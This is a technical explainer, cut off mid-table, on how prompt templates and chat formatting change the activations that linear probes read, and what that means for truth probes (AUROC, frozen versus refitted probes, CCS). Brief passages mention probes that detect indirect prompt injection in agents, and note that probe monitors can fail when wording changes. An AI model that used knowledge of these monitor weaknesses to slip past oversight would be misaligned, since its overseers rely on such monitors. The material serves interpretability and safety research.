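# Prompt templates and chat formatting in probing experiments

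## What a template is and how it reaches the activations a probe reads

Probing is a method for finding out what information a language model's internal computations contain. A researcher runs the model on many inputs with known labels, such as sentences marked true or false, and records some of the numbers the model computes before producing its output. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from those numbers alone. If the probe correctly labels new sentences as true or false, the numbers carry information about truth, or about something that correlates with truth in the researcher's data.

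A researcher can give the model a bare sentence, put the sentence inside a question, or put worked examples before it. The fixed text around every item is the prompt template. Chat models also need a chat template, which adds special tokens to mark where the system, user and assistant turns start and stop. The two are separate settings in lm-evaluation-harness, a program for running benchmarks on language models. According to its *Chat templates* page, the prompt format determines the textual layout and the chat template determines the conversation structure. The rendering is the exact sequence of tokens that the model receives. If two experiments use the same sentences, model and type of probe but different renderings, their probes train on different activations.

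### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer gives every token a new vector that mixes in information from other tokens. These new vectors are called hidden states, or activations. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, puts their usual length between a thousand and ten thousand numbers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states containing about 1.3 million numbers in total.

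A probe normally receives only a small part of the model's activations. The researcher picks a layer and a read position, which is the token (or set of tokens) whose activations go to the probe. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, the read position is the last token of the prompt, just before the model generates anything.

A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a single score:

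z = w · h + b

Here the probe direction w is a vector as long as h, and w · h multiplies their matching entries and adds up the products. The constant b sets where the verdict changes from false to true. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the score to a probability p. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Confident mistakes increase this average the most. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, train their probes this way to detect malicious instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads.

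In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use a variant that subtracts the training set's mean activation μ and drops the constant, giving p = σ(w · (h − μ)). Their simplest dataset has 1,594 sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They train on 1,116 and test on the other 478. Success on the held-out sentences means that a flat boundary separates true from false at that layer. It doesn't show that the model uses the direction, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out.

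The usual test score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a review from medical statistics, explains it as the probability that a randomly drawn positive case scores above a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true sentences the scores 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, −0.3 and −1.2. The true sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so a probe can have a perfect AUROC and still classify every sentence as true if its threshold is too low.

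An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and a value far below it can mean that a probe ranks sentences in the wrong order. When Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain city sentences and tested it on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia."), the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so the probe ranked the negated sentences almost perfectly in reverse. Jayabahu (2026) explains in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that flipping the sign of a score turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so a result far below chance is no evidence that the information has gone.

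To compare two probes, researchers often take the cosine of the angle between their directions. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 the opposite direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.3 is far larger than expected by chance.

A low cosine is harder to interpret. Suppose two probes are (1, 0) and (1, 5), and the second coordinate hardly varies in the data. They rank sentences almost the same way, yet their cosine is only 0.2. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others in Llama-3.3-70B. The ordinary cosine between the probes of two datasets accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while a cosine weighted by how much the test activations vary in each direction accounted for 98%. In *Comparing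 Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found that the ordinary cosine accounted for only 6% on a set of general language benchmarks. A low cosine between two templates' probes is therefore a good reason to test transfer, but not enough to conclude that the probes don't transfer.

### One sentence in five forms

The first two forms below come from Poulis and colleagues; the others put the same sentence into common kinds of context.

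| Form | What the model receives | Where the text ends |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | The city of Paris is in France. | full stop |
| Question and answer cue | Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer: | colon |
| Few-shot context | The city of Lima is in Peru. True. The city of Oslo is in Kenya. False. The city of Paris is in France. | full stop |
| System prompt | You are a careful fact-checker. The city of Paris is in France. | full stop |
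| Full chat template | The sentence as a user's message, with role markers around it | assistant header |

The table shows the system prompt as plain text in front of the sentence. In a chat model, the chat template normally puts the system prompt in its own turn.

Meta's *Llama 3.1* page documents one such template in full. The formatted prompt opens with a token that marks the start of the text, followed by a role header, which is the word "system" between an opening and a closing header token. The system turn starts with two lines that the researcher may not have written, one with the model's knowledge cutoff date and one with today's date. The system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant" in Meta's example) and an end-of-turn token follow. A second header with the word "user" introduces the sentence about Paris, and another end-of-turn token closes it. The prompt ends with an "assistant"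 header, after which the model starts to write. For a base model, one without chat training, the format is just the start token and the text.

Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* calls the closing assistant header the generation prompt, which is optional in the company's model library. The last token belongs to this header if it is included, and usually to the end of the user's turn if it is not. Two researchers who both report applying the chat template and reading the last token can therefore have read different tokens. The guide also warns that the start token is duplicated when a program renders the chat as text and then adds special tokens again while tokenizing it.

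Different models also use different markers. Hugging Face shows two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B. One puts instruction marks before and after each user message, and the other labels each speaker with a role token. Markers can also change within a model family. Llama 4 has new names for its header and end-of-turn tokens, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The "with chat template" condition in an experiment therefore differs from model to model.

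### What can reach the read position

Hidden states pick up context through attention, the step in each layer where a token takes a weighted sum of information from other tokens. Most language models generate text from left to right and use causal attention, which means a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A mask enforces this by adding minus infinity to the attention score of every later token, which makes that token's weight exactly zero. Krishnamurthy states that the derivative of a token's hidden state with respect to the embedding (the input vector) of any later token is therefore zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a program can store the attention data of past tokens and reuse it while the model generates text, because new text never changes it.

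In the few-shot form of the sentence about Paris, the worked examples come before the final full stop, so they can change the activation there. Any other prefix, such as a system prompt or a question, can do the same. Adding a suffix such as "Answer:" to the bare sentence leaves the activation at the full stop unchanged, apart from rounding error, but normally moves the read position. A probe that reads the last token now reads the colon, which has its own hidden state. The question form in the table both changes the activation at the old read position and moves the read position.

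Poulis and colleagues ran controls to separate the effects of these changes. When they replaced the final colon with a full stop, so that the text ended in "Answer.", the probe directions stayed very similar to those of the colon version, especially in the later layers, where truth becomes readable. When they kept the question in front but dropped "Answer" altogether, the directions were closely aligned with those of the bare sentence. The probe direction therefore depended little on the punctuation mark and heavily on whether the probed position came after an answer cue. Causal attention allows the question in front to change the activation at the full stop, but the measurements showed that the question alone hardly moved the probe direction.

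Every sentence in these datasets ends with a full stop, so before the first layer the vectors at that position are identical for true and false sentences, and any difference between them must come through attention. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that probing there works because the vector at the final position combines information from all the preceding text. A probe can read a role marker at the end of a chat template for the same reason. Dong and colleagues apply their probes just after the assistant marker, and note that the exact token varies with the model's chat template.

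Other researchers average activations over several tokens, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues do with the tokens of the assistant's response. If the average includes template tokens, the template contributes to the probe's input directly as well as through attention.

The rule about later text has one exception, which occurs during tokenization, before the model runs. Where a token ends depends on the neighbouring characters, so added text can change the token before it. Zhang and Cao (2026) show in *TokTier* that the Llama-3.1 tokenizer makes "pipe" one token when the text stops there, but replaces it with the single token "pipeline" when "line" follows. Line breaks can have a similar effect on the punctuation before them. A researcher who adds a suffix should check that the token at the old read position still exists. The rule also applies only to left-to-right models. Masked diffusion language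 models, which Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) study in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use context from both sides.

### Shift, rotation and loss of separation

A template adds the same words to every item, but it can change each item's activations differently because each layer mixes the template with the content. Three kinds of change affect a probe in very different ways, and all three can be shown in two dimensions.

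Suppose that under the original template the activations of true sentences scatter around the point (1, 0) and those of false sentences around (−1, 0). Both clouds are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The best probe direction is (1, 0), with the threshold at 0. The table shows what happens to this probe when a new template moves the clouds. Centring means subtracting the new template's mean activation, computed over equal numbers of true and false sentences.

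| Change | Mean of true | Mean of false | AUROC, old probe | Accuracy, old probe | Accuracy after centring | AUROC, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0.998 | 98% | 98% | 0.998 |
| Shift | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.998 | 50% | 98% | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 60° | (0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0.92 | 84% | 84% | 0.998 |
| Rotation by 90° | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 0.998 |
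| Loss of separation | (0.1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) | 0.61 | 58% | 58% | 0.61 |

The AUROC values follow from a standard formula, which Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte use in their proof. The formula divides the gap between the two classes' mean scores by √2 times the spread of the scores. The AUROC is the share of a standard bell curve below the result. With the original gap of 2 and a spread of 0.5, the result is 2.83 and the AUROC is 0.998.

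In the shift, the template has added the vector (3, 0) to every activation. Every score rises by 3, so the ranking of the sentences and the AUROC stay the same. But the threshold at 0 is now below the scores of both classes, so the probe labels every sentence true. This failure would show up in a paper that reports accuracy but not in one that reports only AUROC. The ranking is preserved only when all the test sentences use the same template. If half come in the old form and half in the new, false sentences in the new form (mean score 2) tend to outrank true ones in the old form (mean score 1), and the pooled AUROC drops to 0.77.

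The rotation keeps the distance between the clouds the same but changes the direction of the line between them. At 90 degrees, the classes no longer differ along the old probe's direction, so the probe's AUROC is 0.5. At 180 degrees, the ranking is reversed, as it was on the negated city sentences, and the AUROC falls to 0.002. A new probe trained on the rotated activations again reaches an AUROC of 0.998.

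When the activations of the two classes are no longer separated, a new probe does no better than the old one. The cosine does not reflect this loss of separation, because the line between the class means still points in the same direction.

Centring corrects only the shift, which moves the mean activations of the true and false sentences equally. It subtracts the same vector from every activation, so the difference between the two means stays the same. Rotation and loss of separation remain after centring because they are changes in that difference.

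Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, put the remaining two effects into one formula. They train a probe in one context, centre the test activations of another, and show that the error rate is approximately

Φ(−(d / 2s) · α)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, d the distance between the class means in the new context, s the spread of the scores there, and α the cosine between the old and the new class direction. Rotation lowers α. Loss of separation lowers d/s. With the numbers for the 60-degree turn (d = 2, s = 0.5, α = 0.5) the formula gives Φ(−1), an error of 16%, which matches the 84% in the table.

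The centre in that formula is the midpoint between the two class means, so computing it requires labels. The average of all activations equals this midpoint only when the classes are balanced. If 90% of the sentences under the shifted template were true, the average would be (3.8, 0), close to the mean of the true sentences. Centring on it would put about a third of the true sentences below the threshold.

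### Frozen and refitted probes

The last column of the table belongs to a different experiment from the other columns. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) defines frozen and refitted probes for checkpoints of a model in training, and the same definitions apply to templates. A frozen probe is fitted once and applied unchanged to every condition, while a refitted probe is trained afresh on the activations of each condition.

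Testing a frozen probe shows whether the detector still works when the wording changes, which anyone who plans to use a probe as a monitor needs to know. If the probe is refitted, the test shows instead whether a linear probe can separate the classes under the new template at all.

In the toy example, if the frozen probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the direction separating the classes has turned. If both fail, the classes are no longer separated. These inferences are less reliable with real activations. A template can add noise along the old probe direction, and a refitted probe will then pick another direction even though the class means haven't moved. A refitted probe can also fail because it had too few examples, or succeed by using something that the new template happens to tie to the label. Jayabahu warns that when each condition has its own probe, a difference in scores may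 come from the representation or from the probe, and refitting can't show which.

Findings on real templates fall into three groups. Some suggest that wording matters little, because under a new template the classes stay separated and the probe direction stays roughly the same, with at most a shift to correct. Others suggest that the right question can move the classes further apart, because it gets the model to compute something at the read position that a bare sentence leaves unclear. The rest suggest that the probe reads the wording itself, so its direction depends on layout and phrasing and stops working when they change.

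## The case that wording makes little difference

A language model computes each token's hidden state without access to later text. After the word "Paris", the text might turn to the city's location, its population or its mayor, and later tokens will use attention to retrieve what the model has stored at "Paris". Training rewards good predictions of all those later tokens, so it should favour hidden states that are useful for many continuations. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) apply this to probing in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, arguing that a model that writes from left to right has an incentive to represent a name in a form that suits any future question about it. A probe should then be able to read the location of Paris at "Paris" whether or not the prompt has asked for it, and the template should hardly matter.

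This argument covers only text that comes after the token, but most templates put text before it. A question before the token narrows down what is likely to follow, which weakens the incentive to store everything else. The argument also implies only that the information stays readable, which is enough for a refitted probe but not for a frozen one.

### Place and date probes on Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the idea on six datasets, the largest with 39,585 entries. Three list places (in the world, the United States and New York City) with their coordinates. The others list historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines, all with dates. The researchers ran each name through the Llama-2 base models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters, recorded the hidden state at the name's last token, and fitted a linear regression to predict the coordinates or date from it.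 They scored the predictions with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. At 60% of the depth of the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.36 for places in New York City.

They then varied the text before each name. The baseline was an empty prompt, with only the start token before the name. In another prompt, they asked for the fact ("What is the latitude and longitude of", followed by the place). In a variant, they asked where in the United States or New York the place was, which might help with ambiguous names such as City Hall. They also put ten random tokens before each name. For some datasets, they also wrote the names in capitals.

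Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for the fact in the prompt or adding hints made almost no difference to the probes' R². Random tokens lowered R² by more than they had expected. Capitalizing the names lowered it less, probably by interfering with how the model combines a name's tokens.

A template gives every name the same neighbouring tokens, but Gurnee and Tegmark drew ten new random tokens for each name. The disturbance therefore varied from name to name, and a probe can't learn to subtract something that keeps changing. Their result shows that random tokens are harmful when they change with each name, but not what a fixed string of ten odd tokens would do.

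In all these conditions the probe read the end of the name. With the headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark also tried adding a full stop and reading there instead. This was the only change that clearly improved R².

They built a new set of activations for each prompt, and their method fits a new probe to each set. They don't report testing a probe fitted to one prompt's activations on another prompt's activations. Their R² values could have stayed exactly the same even if the question had rotated the probe direction by 90 degrees. They also didn't try a question about an unrelated fact, which would show whether a model still stores a place's coordinates when the prompt is about something else.

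### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) compared many more templates. They wanted a probe that could answer yes-or-no questions without labels, and lower sensitivity to prompts was a by-product. Their method, contrast-consistent search, first turns each question into a contrast pair, two texts that are identical except for the answer. For example, the question might be whether the sentiment of the film review "I loved this movie." is positive or negative. One text would then end in "positive" and the other in "negative".

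The hidden states at the ends of the two texts differ because the final words are different and because only one of the texts is true. To remove the effect of the words, Burns and colleagues compute the mean activation of all the texts that end in "positive" and subtract it from each one's activation. They do the same for "negative". They compute these means separately for each template, which also removes any shift between templates. They had also balanced the labels in every dataset, so an uneven mix of classes doesn't distort the means.

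A linear probe with a sigmoid then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the first and p⁻ for the second. Training minimizes the average sum of two terms:

consistency = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

If the probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04, which add up to 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 has a consistency term of 0 but a confidence term of 0.25, while one that always gives 0 has a confidence term of 0 but a consistency term of 1. Both terms are small only when one probability is near 1 and the other is near 0. To answer the question, the method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.85 in this example.

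Nothing in these formulas refers to truth, and Farquhar and colleagues later showed that other features can satisfy them too. The loss also does not determine which end of the direction stands for "true", so Burns and colleagues took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on each test set.

They tested six models on ten datasets covering tasks such as sentiment, news topics, story endings and common sense, with 8 to 13 templates for most datasets. They compared the probe with the models' own answers, after adjusting the threshold so that each answer came up half the time. They also trained an ordinary logistic regression on the same activations with labels, to serve as a ceiling. The averages below leave out the model T0, whose training data included nine of the ten datasets. The last two columns give results for only the model UnifiedQA.

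| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across templates | UnifiedQA, normal | UnifiedQA, misleading prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, calibrated | 67.2% | 6.1 points | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 71.2% | 3.2 points | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 points | 89.8% | 90.1% |

Changing the template moved the probe's accuracy about half as much as it moved the accuracy of the model's answers. Some of the remaining 3.2 points is chance. Most test sets had 400 items, which gives an accuracy of 71% a standard error of 2.3 points. However, the templates shared their items, so differences between them are less noisy than that.

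The low spread is limited evidence, though, because Burns and colleagues trained each probe on all of a dataset's templates together. It shows that one direction can work for about nine templates when the probe has seen all of them and the researcher has centred the activations for each one. They came closer to testing new wording when they trained on a few contrast pairs from a single template and tested on all the templates. The probe often still did well, sometimes after training on just one pair, but results varied a lot between datasets. Probes also transferred between datasets, where both the task and the answer words change. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly above the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Here too, Burns and colleagues centred each dataset's activations separately.

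They also tried moving the answer away from the end of the text. In one experiment, the answer word came first, in a sentence saying that the following review expresses a positive (or negative) sentiment, and the probe still read the last token. With the model DeBERTa, the probe's accuracy on Amazon reviews was 93.7%, compared with about 94% for a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa with the usual templates. The model's own outputs, read at the same token, were only 71.6% accurate.

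### A prefix full of wrong answers

The misleading prefix in the table is a few-shot context with absurd answers, which place the 1992 Olympics on the moon and make Abraham Lincoln president in 1955. Burns and colleagues hoped that a model would imitate these answers and get later questions wrong while its hidden states still separated true from false. The prefix hardly affected most of the models, but UnifiedQA's own answers became 9.5 points less accurate, while the probe improved by 1.7 points.

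A prefix with correct answers had much the same effect as one with false answers, so UnifiedQA's answers may have got worse because the text was unusual, rather than because the model was imitating falsehoods. This makes the result weaker evidence than it appears that probes can recover what a model "knows" when its output is wrong, although it is often interpreted that way.

The result also depends on which part of the model the probe uses. The figures in the table come from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. When the probe used states from the decoder, which generates the answer, the prefix lowered its accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's outputs. Burns and colleagues also describe the prefix test as using the same setting as their main results, which implies that they trained the probe on prompts with the prefix. A probe trained without the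 prefix and then tested with it might have done worse.

Even so, the result helps to explain why random tokens did damage in Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment. The absurd questions are also irrelevant, but they are the same for every item, and they did no harm in the encoder. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different models and tasks, but it fits the idea that a refitted probe can still work with strange context as long as that context stays constant.

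### Three wordings of an answer cue

A recent test changed the wording at the end of the prompt. In *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs* (2026), Fang, Shen and colleagues interrupt a model in the middle of its reasoning, add a cue such as "Final answer:", and let it write an answer. They average the hidden states of the answer's tokens and use the averages to pick lines of reasoning that lead to different solutions. The method is called "answer probing", but it doesn't train a classifier.

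One experiment compared three cues on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Two of the cues were "Based on the reasoning so far, the answer is" and "My current best answer is". Across 100 partial solutions by the model Qwen3-8B, the hidden states under different cues had a mean cosine similarity of 0.95. Depending on the cue, the full search had an accuracy of 94.4% to 94.6% and found 69.1% to 69.5% of the possible types of solution. Plain repeated sampling found 61.8%, so the choice of cue mattered far less than the choice of method.

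That is good evidence that rewording has little effect on the search. The cosine of 0.95 is much less reassuring for probes, because it corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, and two unit vectors at that angle are 0.31 apart. The difference between true and false could easily be smaller than that.

Suppose that under one template the activations for true sentences are near (10, 2, 0) and those for false sentences near (10, −2, 0), while under another they are near (10, 0, 2) and (10, 0, −2). A typical sentence's activations under the two templates then have a cosine similarity of 100/104, or about 0.96. Yet the directions from false to true are 90 degrees apart, and a probe trained on the first template scores at chance on the second. The cosine is high because all the activations share a large first coordinate. Centring removes that coordinate, and the cosine falls to 0.

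Fang and colleagues found a similar problem in their own data. Full solutions to the same puzzle were so alike in style and structure that their text embeddings had an average cosine of 0.95. Those similarities were almost useless for telling whether two solutions were of the same type, with an AUROC of 0.57. Cosines between cues should also be high if the model writes the same answer after each cue, because the averages then come from the same tokens.

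### Typos, word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, provide the main evidence against the view that wording matters little. They altered statements and question-answer pairs from four datasets with typos, stray punctuation, negation, Yoda's inverted word order, and machine translation into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so a drop in AUROC can't be explained by a probe direction learned from the original wording.

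The study measured how unfamiliar a text was by its perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probabilities to the text's tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes on simple true-or-false statements started at an AUROC of 0.96 or more and got worse as perplexity rose. This happened with linear probes, small neural networks, and the model's own judgement of whether a statement was correct. The decline was about as steep on exam questions the model answered correctly as on the full set, so missing knowledge doesn't explain it.

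The size of the effect is harder to determine. Haller and colleagues summarize each model by what they call a standardized slope of AUROC against perplexity. With a single predictor, a standardized slope can't go below −1, but theirs reach −5.30, for Llama-3.1-70B on the exam benchmark MMLU. The slopes are therefore better for ranking models than for judging how many AUROC points a probe loses. By this ranking, the 70B model was the most fragile, and the two Gemma 3 models were almost unaffected.

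A flat slope can be misleading, however, because if a probe starts near chance, its performance can't fall much further. For this reason, Haller and colleagues left a small Llama model out of their comparison of model sizes. Most of the slopes for linear probes on Gemma are 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, but probes that stayed at chance would also produce these values.

Negation did not harm the refitted probes, but the frozen probe of Poulis and colleagues ranked negated city sentences in reverse. Together, these results suggest that negation reverses the truth direction but leaves the classes separate. Translation lowered AUROC sharply without making the text measurably less familiar to the model, contrary to what the perplexity account predicts.

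Haller and colleagues altered the items themselves, not the text around them. A few wrong letters in "Paris" may hide which city the sentence is about, leaving the model less to store. They also chose the best layer on the unaltered text and kept it for the altered versions, so truth may have remained readable at another layer. And they didn't test natural paraphrases, which are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. Their results show that separation can break down when the text is damaged or unusual, but an ordinary change of template is a milder intervention.

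In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) tested paraphrases on probes that separate two fine-tuned versions of the same model, one trained on correct answers and one on wrong ones. On paraphrased questions, the AUROC of a frozen direction fell from nearly 1 to between 0.52 and 0.59. In four of five models, however, probes trained on one question set transferred almost perfectly to another with different subjects, so success on new topics doesn't guarantee success on new wording. The result may be weak evidence about truth probes, because fine-tuning leaves a strong trace in the activations whatever the training data contain.

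### Which changes are harmless

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested frozen probes under changes that a developer might make. They gave six models multiple-choice trivia questions and trained probes on the activations just before the answer. They replaced the standard prompt with a minimal or a verbose version and kept the questions and models the same. Under the minimal prompt, ordinary linear probes lost an average of 11.1 AUROC points.

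A different kind of probe, which Bakker and Louizos designed to work on models other than the one it was trained on, changed by only about one point under a new prompt. It describes each question by the angles between its activation and those of 300 reference questions. If the reference questions also go through the new template, a rotation that affects all activations alike leaves every angle unchanged, which may explain the probe's stability. But this probe also uses all the model's layers, while the ordinary one reads a single layer, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made it more stable.

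The view that wording matters little therefore holds up well for refitted probes, as long as the item stays intact and the surrounding text is the same for every item. Probes could still read the information after the addition of a question before a name, a hint about its location or even a page of absurd answers. Negation was harmless too, although it changes the sentence itself. Capitals, typos, inverted word order, translation and clutter that varied from item to item all made the information harder to read.

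For frozen probes, the evidence that wording is harmless covers a much narrower range of changes. Contrast-consistent search often worked on other templates for the same task, but only when each template was centred separately. Without such a correction, ordinary probes lost 11 points when the instructions were shortened, and none of these experiments tested the larger change from plain statements to chats.

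## The case for asking the model a question before reading it

The case for asking a question first depends on reading the model at the point where it is about to answer. After "The city of Paris is in France.", a text can continue in many ways, few of which depend on whether the sentence is true. After "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:", the next word depends almost entirely on whether the sentence is true. A model trained to predict the next token should therefore have computed this by the final colon, and a probe should be able to find it there. Gurnee and Tegmark found that putting a question about coordinates before a place name did not improve how well their probe read the coordinates, but they read the last token of the name, before the model was due to answer.

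*Representation Engineering* (2023) turned this idea into a standard procedure. For instance, a prompt for studying how a model represents happiness tells it to consider the amount of happiness in a text, presents the text, and ends with "The amount of happiness is". The probe normally reads the activations at that last token, just before the model would fill in the amount. *Representation Engineering* calls the design of the task critical and warns that a text full of the concept doesn't by itself guarantee a strong response in the activations.

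### Nine tasks with and without a question

Poulis and colleagues compared bare sentences with questions on nine true-or-false tasks. They used Llama chat models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 chat models with 2 and 9 billion.

| Task | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
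| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: (six cities) |
| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
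| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

Poulis and colleagues used the bare sentence and four templates that start with a question and end with "Answer:". The question in one template is "Is the following correct?", and in another it is whether the statement is TRUE or FALSE. In the other two, it is whether the model can evaluate the truthfulness of a statement, or the correctness of an arithmetic expression. They trained a separate probe for each combination of task, template and layer, always on the last token.

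In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adding a question to the prompt changed the probe direction a great deal, but the four question templates all gave similar directions. On the recall tasks F0 to F2, the direction for bare sentences was almost perpendicular to the direction with "Is the following correct?" added. On counting and arithmetic, the two directions were more alike in the last layers.

The researchers then froze the bare-sentence probes and tested them on the question form. The F0 and F1 recall probes lost a lot of performance only in certain layers, although the angles suggested they would fail in all of them. The counting probes did badly throughout, even though their directions had turned less by the last layers. The arithmetic probes got worse without collapsing. Their largest drop was on A1 in layer 12, where the probe had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on its own template.

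A probe can still work after a new template turns the direction separating true from false sentences by nearly 90 degrees, if the two classes are far enough apart. Suppose the classes are ten standard deviations apart under the new template, and the old probe direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the line between their means. The means still differ by two standard deviations along the old direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. Simple city sentences separate very cleanly, which may be why their probes often kept working.

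The best evidence for asking a question is that it improves transfer between tasks when training and testing use the same template. In layer 25, a probe trained on bare A1 equations had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the recall tasks, and adding a question raised it to 1.0. Probes trained on bare A2 equations transferred poorly, but with a question they reached 0.96. A3 probes also improved, except under "Is the following correct?", where the probe scored only 0.59 on A3 itself. The question about evaluating an arithmetic expression helped less than the others. The model seems to represent the correctness of a sum and the truth of a fact more similarly when it has to judge them than when it only reads them.

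However, asking a question did not make truth easier to read within a task. Refitted probes often succeeded only at later layers after a question, especially on F3, and some had a lower peak than with bare sentences. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor under every template. The gain also differed in the Gemma models, where questions helped probes trained on the counting tasks, rather than the arithmetic ones, transfer to simple recall. Asking a question therefore makes the truth direction more similar across some tasks, but which tasks depends on the model.

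### The question and the answer cue

The question templates put a question before the bare sentence and an answer cue after it. Four controls help to separate the effects of the question and the cue.

| Before the sentence | After the sentence | Direction compared with bare sentence | Transfer between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the following correct? | Answer: | Nearly perpendicular on recall tasks | Better from arithmetic to recall |
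| Is the following correct? | Answer. | Almost the same result as with the colon | Not reported |
| Is the following correct? | Nothing | Closely aligned | Not reported |
| Green table running bright. | Answer: | Low cosine, but higher than after a real question | Similar to bare sentences |
| Read the following sentence. | Answer: | Low cosine, but higher than after a real question | Similar to bare sentences |

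The full-stop and no-cue versions showed that the change in probe direction comes from the answer cue. The random-word and neutral-instruction versions keep that cue but replace the question with text of the same token length. Refitted probes could still decode truth in both cases. Their directions differed from the bare-sentence direction in most layers, though less than after a real question. The cue can therefore change the probe direction even without a question about truth. But transfer between tasks was similar to that for bare sentences, so the improved transfer from arithmetic to recall also required a question about correctness.

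For the version with a question and no cue, Poulis and colleagues compared only directions, so they didn't rule out a gain in transfer. Such a gain seems unlikely, because adding the question changed each task's direction only slightly. The simplest explanation for the results of all the controls is that the cue calls for an answer at the read position, and the question determines what that answer is about.

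### Questions about users and lies

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, had already used a similar method to find out what a chatbot infers about its user. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write conversations in which the user had a given age group, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status. They then ran the conversations through Llama-2-Chat-13B and trained two kinds of probe. A "reading" probe used the last token of the phrase "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, and so on), added as the start of a chatbot message. A "control" probe used the end of the user's last message, with no added phrase. "Control" here means controlling the model's behaviour, not an experimental control.

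The reading probes were 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate on every attribute. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) later trained a text-only baseline on counts of short word and letter sequences from the same conversations. The table also shows how accurate the model's own completions were when Chen and colleagues listed the possible answers and let it finish the sentence.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Text-only baseline | Model's completion |
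|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 60% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 86% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | 45% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 77% |

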